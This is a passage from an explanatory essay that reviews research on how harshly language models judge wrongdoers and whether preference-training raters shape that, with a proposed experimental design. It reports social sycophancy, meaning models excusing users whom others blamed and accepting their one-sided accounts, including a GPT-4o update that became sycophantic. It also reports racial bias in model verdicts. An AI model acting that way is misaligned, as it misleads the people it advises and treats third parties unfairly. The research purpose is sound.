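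Fulay and colleagues also trained another set of reward models to prefer true statements over false ones. These models scored right-leaning statements about the death penalty roughly 0.15 points higher than left-leaning ones. The paper's summary lists the death penalty among the topics where the left-leaning bias is weakest or reversed, but this applies only to these models. Their training data contained very little politics, so punitive raters are an unlikely explanation.

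More recent work covers more models but doesn't address this question. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 reward models on stereotypes, safety and ethics, and analysed five of them, all released in 2024, in depth. In one test, the models had to tell reasonable from unreasonable claims about justice, and the five chose correctly in 84 to 91 percent of pairs. This kind of test needs an agreed answer, and the till case doesn't have one.

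Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that an overall bias score near zero did not mean a model was neutral, because opposite biases could cancel out. The leading reward models favoured sentences that went against stereotypes about race and religion, but preferred stereotypical ones about gender and professions. Results also depended on the prompt's wording. On one set of everyday moral questions, a model's accuracy rose from 39 to almost 100 percent when the prompt stated the task explicitly. A test of reward models' punitiveness would therefore need to report different offences separately and try several wordings.

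## How harshly do current models judge and punish?

Language models punished unfair behaviour more often than people did in an economic game, but they convicted less often in a mock trial and excused many users whom other people would blame. These comparisons used finished models, so they can't show whether raters caused the differences. Several of the studies used models from 2024, and even the newer models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came out in April 2026.

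### Prison sentences

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude chose in two fictional cases involving rape and violence with those chosen by 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges', and all the models came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. Nobody knows the correct sentence, so the researchers used this average in its place and concluded that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

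A model can pass this test and still be harsher than the judges. Suppose five judges give the same offender 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. The average sentence is 8 years, and the judges' sentences differ from it by an average of 2.4 years. A model that always gives 10 years differs from it by only 2 years, so it counts as more accurate than the judges. If it replaced them, offenders would no longer get different sentences for the same crime, but they would spend a quarter more time in prison on average. A model that always gave 6 years would get the same accuracy score.

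The comparison of variation is also uneven, because the 123 judges are different people, while repeated answers from one model are more like one judge sentencing the same offender many times. If a thousand shop managers all ask one model about the till, they may hear roughly the same view instead of the range they would hear from a thousand friends, and any harshness in that view will affect all their employees.

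*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study of real criminal cases, measured both the severity and the consistency of sentences. The models' sentences were about as severe as the courts' and correlated strongly with them. The correlation alone would not show similar severity, since a model that added two years to every sentence would correlate perfectly with the courts. Gazal Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph (2024) posted the study's data, *AI and Human Judges DATA 171024.csv*, in October 2024, so its models are more than two years old. The study also tested how well models predict what courts do. A model's accurate prediction is weak evidence of the sentence it would recommend, just as a lenient lawyer can correctly predict a ten-year sentence while thinking it far too long.

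Models can be consistent from one run to the next and still react to details that shouldn't matter. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, found that the order of the evidence affected GPT-4o's judgments of criminal cases. The effect was weaker in GPT-5.2, and careful prompting didn't reliably remove it from either model. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested whether a victim's virtue or a person's prestige sways models as it sways people. The models did modestly better than people, but results varied between models.

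### Rules and exceptions

Suppose the shop's handbook says that anyone who takes cash from the till will be dismissed, and the employee took the 400 dollars for an urgent prescription. The manager must weigh the rule against the circumstances. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash handle this kind of conflict in legal cases. In six experiments using short written cases, they compared the models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, and collected about 50,000 decisions.

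People balanced the law against what seemed just, but the models mostly didn't. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, they largely ignored justice, and when told to decide by what was just, they disregarded the legal rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for the people involved, or to predict a judge's decision instead of making one, but they were still much more rigid than people.

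Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, found a similar preference for rules in GPT-4o. They repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided an appeal in an international war crimes case. Posner and Saran varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. This seems to conflict with Katz and Zamir's finding that precedents had little effect. But a precedent may matter much more when it is the rule in dispute than when the model already has a clear rule to apply.

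Following rules rigidly can produce lenient advice as well as harsh advice. A model that follows the handbook strictly would recommend dismissing the employee who needed medicine. If the handbook prescribed a written warning for a first theft, the same model would recommend only a warning, even for a thief who laughed about it. The severity of the advice would then depend mainly on whoever wrote the handbook, or on whether the manager mentioned the handbook.

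### Guilty verdicts

*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) repeated a mock-juror experiment by Fraser and colleagues (2023), using GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of people. The models read an eight-page transcript of a fictional sexual assault trial. The 24 versions of the transcript varied the defendant's race and job, the number of accusers, and how long the alleged victim had waited before reporting the assault. Each model judged every version 32 times, for a total of 2,304 responses. The models estimated the probability of guilt, from 0 to 100, and gave a verdict.

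| Jurors | Average estimate of guilt | Standard deviation | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Fraser and colleagues) | 58.8 | 22 to 32, depending on the version | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 61.8 | 9.6 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 2.7 | |
| o1 | 66.6 | 11.8 | |
| All three models | 63.6 | | 21% |

The models rated the defendant more likely to be guilty than people did, but convicted him less than half as often. Sun and colleagues infer that the models applied a higher standard of proof. We can estimate how much higher by assuming that each group's estimates of guilt follow a bell curve and that jurors convict whenever their estimate passes some threshold. Since 49 percent of people convicted, their threshold would be just above their average estimate, at about 59 or 60. The models convicted 21 percent of the time, which puts their threshold at about 71. With the human threshold, they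 would have convicted about two thirds of the time.

Conviction rates also differed widely between the models behind the 21 percent average. The paper's regression tables imply that Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never convicted, although its text reports no significant difference between the models' verdicts. If so, the other two models convicted about 31 percent of the time on average, still well below the human figure.

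Calling these models lenient would be misleading. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a juror who thinks there is a 29 percent chance that the defendant is innocent has reasonable doubt. The models may have followed the transcript's instructions to jurors more strictly than people did, which would fit Katz and Zamir's results. A manager who is unsure whether an employee took money might therefore get cautious advice from a model that would recommend dismissal if the manager were certain.

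### What happens when the defendant speaks

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested 20 newer models as jurors on 500 disputed criminal cases, in which the defendant could plausibly claim, for example, self-defence or a lack of intent. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. The models made 432,000 decisions in the role of invented jurors, whose politics ranged from very conservative to very liberal. They judged each case with and without a statement from the defendant, which could express remorse, ask for sympathy or justify the act.

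Wu scored each verdict's severity from 0 (not guilty) to 15, with scores above 5 counting as felonies. The table shows how the statement changed the verdicts of four of the models.

| Model | Verdict unchanged | More lenient | Harsher | Average change in severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 15% | 5% | −0.55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 9% | 9% | +0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 8% | 14% | +0.39 |
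| Qwen3 | 70% | 11% | 19% | +0.59 |

Most verdicts stayed the same, but 15 of the 20 models became harsher on average after the defendant spoke. Wu relates this to research finding that emotional appeals can backfire with human jurors, who take them as a sign of guilt. The content of the statements could also explain it. In one of Wu's cases, a woman accused of stabbing her partner says he came at her with a bottle and she reacted. A juror who had doubted that she stabbed him can now be sure, and may switch from "not guilty" to manslaughter without holding her emotion against her.

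The study had no human jurors, so Wu compares the models with earlier research, including an experiment in which about 66 to 75 percent of people kept their first impression of a case. The invented jurors' politics strongly affected how severe their verdicts were, and they were generally harsher towards defendants whose background differed from theirs. The verdicts therefore partly show how a model expects a conservative or a liberal to vote, and we can't treat them as the model's own views. A user who tells a chatbot to "answer as a tough, old-fashioned boss" may also get harsher advice than the model would otherwise give.

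### Race and dialect

In Sun and colleagues' mock trial, the odds of the models giving a guilty verdict were 1.58 times as high for White defendants as for Black ones. Fraser's human jurors had shown a bias in the same direction. GPT-4o and o1 both gave White defendants higher estimates of guilt, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no clear difference. Before giving their verdicts, the models rated White defendants as less credible and more like a typical sex offender, and these ratings statistically explained part of the difference in guilt estimates.

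Race mattered much less than the accusations. The odds of a guilty verdict were 18 times as high with five accusers as with one, and 1.25 times as high for a dentist as for a landscaper.

Dialect may have the opposite effect from a stated race. Sun and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models judged simulated criminal cases where the defendant spoke either African American English or Standard American English. Race was never mentioned, but the models were more likely to convict the speakers of African American English and recommended harsher punishments for them.

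The two studies used different cases and models, so we can't be sure that the difference comes from how the model learned about the defendant's race. But if it does, a developer who tested a model only by changing "Black" to "White" in a prompt could find no bias against Black people, or even a bias in their favour, and still release a model that treats some of them more harshly. In the till case, the manager might not mention the employee's race but paste in her text message explaining why she took the money, and its wording could indicate her race to the model.

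Asking models directly can also fail to reveal a bias. Sun and colleagues also showed the models pairs of transcripts that differed in only one respect, and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty. They report no racial bias from GPT-4o or o1 in this test, although both had rated White defendants as more likely to be guilty when they saw one transcript at a time. Claude mostly refused to choose.

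### Punishing unfairness

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 Chinese adults with four models in an economic game where an observer can pay to punish unfair treatment. The study covers 796,100 decisions, including those from a follow-up experiment with 142 more people.

Each participant played 60 rounds. In each round, one player divided 30 points with another, keeping 15 to 20. The observer had 10 points and could pay a price, which varied from 0 to 9 points, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The other player's share did not change.

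Liu and colleagues gave each copy of a model the age, gender and psychological test scores of one human participant, and told it to forget that it was an AI. They then repeated the test without these profiles.

| Player | Rounds punished, with a human profile | Rounds punished, without a profile |
|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 85% |
| o3-mini | 68% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 83% |
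| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 83% |

All four models punished about twice as often as people, with or without a profile, so playing a human participant can't explain the difference. Three of the four punished slightly less with a profile.

The 83 percent figure may reflect a simple rule of punishing every unequal split and no equal one, since five of the six possible splits were unequal. GPT-3.5 punished more often than that, so it must sometimes have punished people who had divided the points equally. Human participants punished more often as the split became more unequal, whereas the models' punishment jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed high. The models therefore often took all 16 points from someone who had kept one point more than an equal share.

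People also punished less when it cost them more. Cost had less effect on three of the models, and GPT-3.5 punished more often as the price rose. But a model has no use for the points, whereas the human players kept what they saved. Even the human players had little at stake, since a point was worth 0.01 yuan and the highest price in any round was about one US cent.

Some of the models' harshness may come from how Liu and colleagues set up the game:

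- The models' instructions said that a 15–15 split may be fair and that other splits are "not absolutely fair". This comes close to stating the rule that the models seemed to follow.
- Players rated their emotions before deciding. In the follow-up experiment, both people and models punished more when they had to do this than when they didn't.
- Players could only punish or accept. As Malle reports, people often prefer to compensate the victim when a game allows it, and a model might too.

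The till case allows a moderate response, a warning with repayment, which this game lacked. A model that takes everything from an unfair player could still recommend the warning. Or it might apply the same all-or-nothing rule to the employee, and punish taking 4 dollars from the till as harshly as taking 400.

### Responsibility without consequences

In some cases, models agree with people about who is responsible but draw very different conclusions from that. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models kidney transplant cases that people had judged in an earlier study. They tested seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. Two patients need the same kidney, and the one who doesn't get it will probably die within a year. Patient A has no unhealthy habits. Patient B smokes, drinks heavily, abuses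 drugs or eats badly, which may have contributed to the kidney failure.

| Question about Patient B | Scale | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the habit? | 1 to 5 | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Responsible for the organ failure? | 1 to 5 | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| Responsible for not getting the kidney? | 1 to 5 | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| Own fault for not getting the kidney? | 1 to 7 | 4.84 | 2.90 |
| Unfair to decide on the basis of the habit? | 1 to 7 | 3.90 | 5.61 |

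The last two questions come from a second set of cases, in which Patient B had given up the habit and had the same prospects as Patient A. Saving A would do no more medical good than saving B, so the main reason left for preferring A was that B deserved the kidney less. Most people accepted that reason: 67.6 percent chose Patient A, 3.2 percent chose Patient B, and about 29 percent wanted a random choice. The models favored a random choice in 82.6 percent of trials.

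Llama 4 Scout almost always chose Patient A and never chose at random, which made it stricter than people. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern overall, but gave the kidney to Patient B about 20 percent of the time.

Hosseini and colleagues argue that the models recognise responsibility but apply the principle that everyone should have an equal chance. They examined explanations from five of the models. When a model rated Patient B as highly responsible but still chose at random, its explanation acknowledged the responsibility and appealed to fairness 97 percent of the time. This figure is approximate because it comes from an automated keyword search.

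The models might instead have been avoiding a hard choice. When Hosseini and colleagues replaced "decide randomly" with "decline to choose" for five models, the models still chose this option in 59 percent of answers, compared with 79 percent for the original wording. Earlier questions and cases also affected the answers. Models that saw only the allocation question chose to decide randomly 64 percent of the time. However, a 2025 study by Dickerson and colleagues found that models rarely flipped a coin between patients who differed in age, health or number of dependants. Models therefore do choose between patients in some cases, but seem particularly reluctant to do so on the basis of blame.

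The models were also much more forgiving of ignorance than people were. When Patient B had known the risks, the models' average rating for fault was 3.82 out of 7. When B hadn't known and couldn't easily have found out, it fell to 1.45. People's average ratings differed by at most 0.61 points depending on what B knew. The models' leniency towards ignorance also makes their ratings of responsibility for the habit match people's less closely. In the second set of cases, some of which involved ignorant patients, the models rated B's responsibility for the habit at 5.38 out of 7, compared with 5.95 for people.

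The studies of kidneys and of unfair splits both concern whether someone should be worse off because of past conduct, and the models' answers differed from people's in opposite directions in the two studies. Refusing someone a kidney isn't punishment in the ordinary sense, though, because nobody intends it as a rebuke. For the employee at the till, the kidney results suggest that a model might readily rate her as responsible for the missing money and still be reluctant to recommend dismissing her. Its answer might be especially lenient if nobody had told her that staff couldn't borrow from the till.

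### Excusing the user

Models judge strangers in mock trials and economic games, but when a user asks whether their own behaviour was wrong, the model judges the person it is talking to. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on posts from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was in the wrong. It used 2,000 posts in which the top comment blamed the writer and 2,000 in which it didn't.

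In one post, the writer found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. The top comment blamed the writer, because visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and said they weren't at fault.

On average, the models cleared 42 percent of the writers whom Reddit had blamed, though the rate ranged from 18 to 65 percent across models. The true figure may be higher, because Cheng and colleagues counted a model as blaming the writer if it acknowledged any wrongdoing.

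This figure alone isn't clear evidence of leniency, since a model that tossed a coin would clear 50 percent of the writers Reddit blamed. A lenient model would also make the opposite mistake, blaming writers Reddit cleared, less often. The top comment is also an imperfect standard, because people who enjoy judging strangers online may be stricter than the public.

A second test in the same study provides more direct evidence of leniency. Cheng and colleagues gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered. The models offered comfort without criticism in 76 percent of their answers, compared with 22 percent for people, and accepted the user's description of the situation in 90 percent, compared with 60. They were also more likely to suggest only ways of coping, such as talking things over, when a person would have recommended a more decisive step (53 percent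 compared with 17).

Cheng and colleagues call this behaviour social sycophancy, which they define as protecting the user's self-image too much. Earlier research on sycophancy had mostly tested whether models agree with users' factual mistakes. The wider definition includes questions without a correct answer, such as whether the employee did anything wrong by borrowing $400 she meant to return. It also includes ordinary kindness, and it isn't obvious that human answers, which offer comfort only 22 percent of the time, are the right standard.

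These models date from before mid-2025, and preference training may encourage the behaviour, because Cheng and colleagues found that preference datasets reward it too.

### One trait or several?

Models were harsher than people in the punishment game and milder about the kidney. In the mock trial, they were more convinced of the defendant's guilt but less willing to convict. A general shift towards severity or leniency can't produce this pattern, because the difference would go in the same direction in every task.

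Some models could still be consistently harsher than others. Among people, general punitiveness predicts particular choices, as Rose and colleagues found when they asked about doubling prison sentences. Testing this in models would require giving one set of models all of these tasks and checking whether those that punish most in the game also convict most often and excuse users least. The existing studies used mostly different models, and the little overlap doesn't suggest a strong general trait. Llama 4 Scout was the strictest model in the kidney task, but a Llama 4 model was one of only five in Wu's study that became more lenient after the defendant's statement. This is weak evidence, because Wu measured how much the statement changed a verdict, not how harsh the model was to begin with.

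A preference for equal treatment could explain two of the results that seem to conflict. A model that strongly favors equal treatment would punish anyone who takes more than half the points, which looks harsh, and would give two patients the same chance of a kidney, which looks lenient. This explanation is speculative because the two studies had no models in common, and it doesn't explain the guilty verdicts or the excuses for users.

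The options a model is given may also affect how harsh it looks, and the same may be true of human raters. Observers in the punishment game could not choose a mild penalty, while models judging the patients could avoid blaming anyone by choosing at random.

Whether the model is judging its user or a third party may matter most for everyday advice. The existing comparison between Reddit posts and criminal cases doesn't isolate this factor, because the posts also concern rudeness and selfishness more often than crime, and the model gets only the writer's side. A better test would present the same facts about a theft twice, once from the manager's point of view and once from the employee's.

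If models are sycophantic and side with whoever is asking, they would judge the employee leniently when she asks and harshly when her manager does. If she writes that she borrowed 400 dollars for medicine and asks whether she did anything wrong, the model would reassure her. If her manager writes that a thief has betrayed his trust and asks how to get rid of her, the model would accept his description and explain how to dismiss her.

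## Does a model's harshness or leniency come from its raters?

No known study shows that raters make a model harsher or more lenient towards wrongdoers. The closest evidence is about sycophancy, and it suggests that raters' comparisons are not its main cause. In three small open models, most of the tendency to side with the user existed before preference training began. But one of the three became much more likely to blame users during preference training, so that stage can change how a model judges people.

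### Five possible sources

Suppose the shop manager gets advice from a model to dismiss the employee and call the police. The severity of that advice could come from any of five sources, and we can tell them apart by what would change the advice.

| Source | How it could produce severe advice | What should change the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The text contains many stories, forum posts and company policies in which thieves lose their jobs | A different starting model, even with the same later training |
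| Example answers | Whoever wrote the examples recommended dismissal | Different examples |
| Raters' comparisons | Raters picked severe answers more often | Different raters, with everything else the same |
| AI feedback | The grading model scores severe answers higher | A different grading model |
| Developers' rules | A written rule calls for dismissal | A different rule |

Christian and colleagues found some evidence for the first source. Reward models trained on identical comparisons still had different values, which they had kept from their starting models. To separate all five sources, researchers need copies of a model from each stage of training, which companies rarely release.

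### Sycophancy at each stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied three families of models whose developers do release such copies: SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. They gave each copy three tests of sycophancy:

- In the first, the model answered questions about maths and medicine, and a user then objected, sometimes citing an invented paper. The score is how often the model gave up a correct answer.
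- In the second, users described themselves and their opinions, then asked which side the model took. A score of 50 percent is neutral.
- The third used Cheng and colleagues' advice questions and Reddit posts. The score averages four measures, including how often the model comforted the user and how often it avoided direct guidance.

| Test | Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
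|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
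| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92 percent of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four, and left it unchanged in one. The biggest increase after fine-tuning, an 11.7-point rise in OLMo's agreement with users' opinions, came from a later stage that rewards answers a computer can check.

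On the advice test, which is the most relevant to leniency, supervised fine-tuning produced the largest jump in all three model families. The scores after pretraining are less reliable because the models at that stage often produced rambling or irrelevant text. Yang and colleagues counted only the coherent answers, which made up between 15 and 48 percent of the total.

Preference training raised Tülu's agreement with users' opinions from 84.8 to 92.0 percent. That increase understates the effect of training, because a score that starts so high can't rise by many points. The odds of agreement roughly doubled, from 5.6:1 to 11.5:1.

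The choice of measures also affects the count. The average in the table leaves out three of the seven measures in Cheng and colleagues' test. One of the three is how often a model avoided giving direct guidance when replying to a Reddit writer whom the forum had blamed. Preference training raised this rate by 18 points in OLMo and about 16 in Tülu, but lowered it by 4 in SmolLM3. If we average all seven measures, Tülu's score rises slightly during preference training, and the count becomes five of nine.

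Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of activity inside each model that distinguished answers that agreed with the user from answers that disagreed. Strengthening this pattern made SmolLM3 and Tülu much more sycophantic, but had little effect on OLMo at the layer they chose. They then measured how strongly samples of the training data activated the pattern.

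On average, the fine-tuning examples activated it about as strongly as the preference data or more strongly, except in OLMo. The models also saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference pairs. The four datasets with the strongest activation in each family were all fine-tuning datasets.

This is suggestive, but the number of examples is a poor measure of their influence. A preference pair trains the model on the difference between two answers, so a small number of pairs that consistently favor flattery could have a large effect. In all three families, the preferred answers activated the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones.

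### Verdicts on the user

None of these tests measures punitiveness, because none covers what should happen to a wrongdoer. A model that comforts every user might still advise a manager to dismiss a thief. The study is relevant to one kind of leniency, though, excusing the person who asks.

Yang and colleagues measured this more directly in a test outside the nine comparisons. They gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had blamed, and required them to judge each writer either at fault or not at fault.

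| Model | Blamed writers cleared after pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 0.2% | 81.7% | 54.2% | 65.6% |
| OLMo 3 | 99.7% | 88.4% | 90.6% | 90.2% |
| Tülu 3 | 80.0% | 95.2% | 99.1% | 99.4% |

Yang and colleagues warn that at the stage shown in the first column, the models gave almost the same answer whatever the post said. The very harsh figure for SmolLM3 and the very lenient one for OLMo therefore show which label each model tended to produce, and we can't use them to tell whether harshness or leniency comes from pretraining text.

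The same doubt applies to the finished Tülu model, although the paper raises it only for the early copies. In another test, the models judged 1,591 conflicts twice, once from each person's side. Tülu found both people not at fault in 99.7 percent of the conflicts. It may be extremely lenient, or it may produce "not at fault" whenever it has to choose between two labels.

After preference training, the share of blamed writers that SmolLM3 cleared fell by more than 27 percentage points. Part of the drop came from answers without a verdict, which counted as not clearing the writer. Among answers that gave one, the share still fell from about 92 to 66 percent. Preference training can therefore make a model much more willing to blame its user, even if it isn't the main source of sycophancy.

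### Why raters could still matter

The idea that raters cause sycophancy has a reasonable basis. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues found that people and reward models often prefer well-written sycophantic answers. Cheng and colleagues later reported a related experiment in *Science*, described in Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series*. Participants trusted sycophantic answers more and were more likely to want to use the same AI again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. If the employee asked such a model about the till, its reassurance might make her less likely to offer to repay the money.

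However, those participants were reading flattery about themselves, whereas a rater who compares answers to the manager's question is reading flattery about someone else and may have no reason to want the manager reassured.

Raters can also prefer flattery without making a model more flattering. If the model already flatters users in nearly every answer, raters have few unflattering answers to reject. Training on preference data also rewards other qualities, such as accuracy, which could explain why two of the three models became less likely to give up a correct answer.

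Yang and colleagues' study is also limited in what it can show about human raters, because developers used stronger commercial models to write a sizable part of the fine-tuning data. Those commercial models had themselves been through preference training, so raters' tastes could have reached the small models through the examples they wrote. The study would then attribute the raters' influence to fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and, as a preliminary check, scored a dataset of human preferences. It activated the sycophancy pattern less than the small models' own training data did. This doesn't rule out the indirect route, because the commercial models learned from other data.

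Second, many of the comparisons may not come from people. The name of one of SmolLM3's preference datasets includes both Qwen3 32B, a large model, and Qwen3 0.6B, a very small one. This suggests that the developers treated the large model's answer as the better one without asking a rater. A study of such data tests preference training as a method, but shows little about what human raters would have taught the model.

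### What the companies' rules ask for

Developers' rules are the easiest source to examine, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs. Neither company's rules settle how severely the manager should treat the employee.

OpenAI released a new edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. The new edition has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social and professional norms. The people affected would include the employee, even though she isn't the one asking.

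*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise consequences the user has overlooked, but should not treat its guess about what he would eventually decide as his decision. This applies well to an angry manager. If he wrote that he was about to call the police, the model might point out that he hasn't heard the employee's explanation, and then leave the choice to him. If he had no plan and asked what to do, the passage would give the model little help in choosing between a warning and dismissal.

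The Model Spec also ranks instructions. An earlier edition (OpenAI, 2025) placed instructions from companies that build products on OpenAI's models above those from users, and Mowshowitz finds this ranking essentially unchanged. A supermarket chain could tell its AI assistant for staff to recommend dismissal for any theft, and the model should normally comply even if raters had preferred warnings. OpenAI wants models to follow this ranking "even when some people might disagree with the result".

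Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of rules for action, whereas Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* emphasises character and virtue. The constitution is the "final authority" on Anthropic's vision for Claude, and the company intends all its other training to be consistent with it. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic wants Claude to handle real decisions with wisdom and sensitivity.

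*Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* points out that, apart from a few absolute prohibitions, the constitution mostly avoids taking a stand on specific values. Under the constitution, Claude should lean towards balanced information on political questions, so it should usually give both sides of the death penalty debate. But the theft from the till is a practical problem, and the constitution leaves the recommendation the manager wants to Claude's judgment, which is a product of training.

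Lawfare argues that the constitution is less neutral than it looks, because its core values, including privacy, autonomy and individual wellbeing, are typical of rich Western democracies. But these values don't clearly favour one answer about the till. Concern for the employee's wellbeing may favour a warning, while respect for the manager's autonomy may favour helping him carry out his decision.

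We would therefore expect a model following the Model Spec to mention what the manager had overlooked and then help with his choice, and a model following the constitution to weigh both people's interests. Either model could recommend a warning or dismissal, and example answers, raters and grading models can all influence which it recommends.

Models also don't always follow the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports, and Anthropic acknowledges something similar about Claude. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, which the Model Spec prohibited. Yang and colleagues list OpenAI's report on this episode among the works that link sycophancy to human preferences. A large commercial model may therefore have behaved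 differently from the three small ones they tested.

The influence of rules is also hard to separate from that of raters. OpenAI compared how people ranked four answers with how a reasoning model ranked them when told to apply the Model Spec. It cautioned that earlier training on data related to human preferences had probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec.

### How to test it directly

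No known study has tested this directly, but researchers could. They would first give raters a punitiveness questionnaire and divide them into a harsher and a milder group. This should happen some weeks before the rating task, since some volunteers in the celebrity study said a questionnaire had influenced their ratings. The questions should cover workplaces and schools as well as prisons, because views on crime may not carry over to other settings.

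Both groups would then compare pairs of answers to the same cases, with the same instructions. Researchers would assign cases to raters at random within each group. Each pair would contain a severe and a lenient answer of similar length, clarity and politeness.

The number of raters depends on the difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose 58 percent of the harsher group and 49 percent of the milder group prefer the severe answer. The usual formula for the number of independent judgments needed from each group is

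n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The calculation is

n = 7.84 × (0.2436 + 0.2499) / 0.0081 ≈ 480.

Judgments from the same rater aren't independent. If each rater judges m cases and the correlation between one rater's judgments is 0.1, researchers have to multiply n, the number of judgments they would need if all were independent, by 1 + (m − 1) × 0.1. For 20 cases per rater, the multiplier is 2.9.

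| Cases per rater | Judgments needed per group | Raters needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 480 |
| 5 | 670 | 134 |
| 20 | 1,390 | 70 |
| 100 | 5,200 | 52 |

Asking each rater to judge 100 cases instead of 20 would reduce the number of raters needed per group by only about 18, while nearly quadrupling the total number of judgments. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 51.5 versus 47 percent, would require many more raters, about 280 per group at 20 cases each.

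These numbers show only that the two groups' labels differ. To find out whether training passes the difference on to a model, researchers would train several copies of the same starting model on each group's labels, using the same settings. One copy per group isn't enough, because identical labels can produce somewhat different models from one training run to the next. The difference between the groups' models would have to be clearly larger than the differences among models trained on the same group's labels. The starting model should also give severe and lenient advice about equally often, so that its advice has room to change.

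The researchers would then test the models on cases that no rater had seen. These would involve different offences and be told by both the manager and the employee. The researchers could also repeat the training with a written rule about proportionate responses, or with a grading model in place of some raters, to see how much of the difference remained.

The models should write advice in their own words as well as choose between two answers, because a preference in forced choices may not carry over to other tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and found that each model's choices were highly consistent. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other writing won a competition. Judges who didn't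 know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the model's favoured outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better piece 76.8 percent of the time.

Giving advice about punishment is more like making the original choices than writing an essay is, so the preference might carry over better to advice. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations.

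Researchers can't assign punitiveness at random, so even a clear result could have another explanation. Harsher raters may also differ in education or prefer more decisive answers, and a model could learn to reflect those differences instead of the raters' severity. Matching the groups on education and on their preferences in cases unrelated to wrongdoing would reduce this problem.

A second experiment could avoid this problem by randomly assigning half of the raters to read the research summary on deterrence from Rose and colleagues' study. In that study, reading the summary made people much less likely to support doubling prison sentences. Because the assignment is random, any systematic difference between the two groups' labels would come from the summary. The experiment would test whether training passes a difference in harshness on to the model, but not whether raters' lasting attitudes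 produce such a difference.

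## How should conflicting judgments about punishment be combined?

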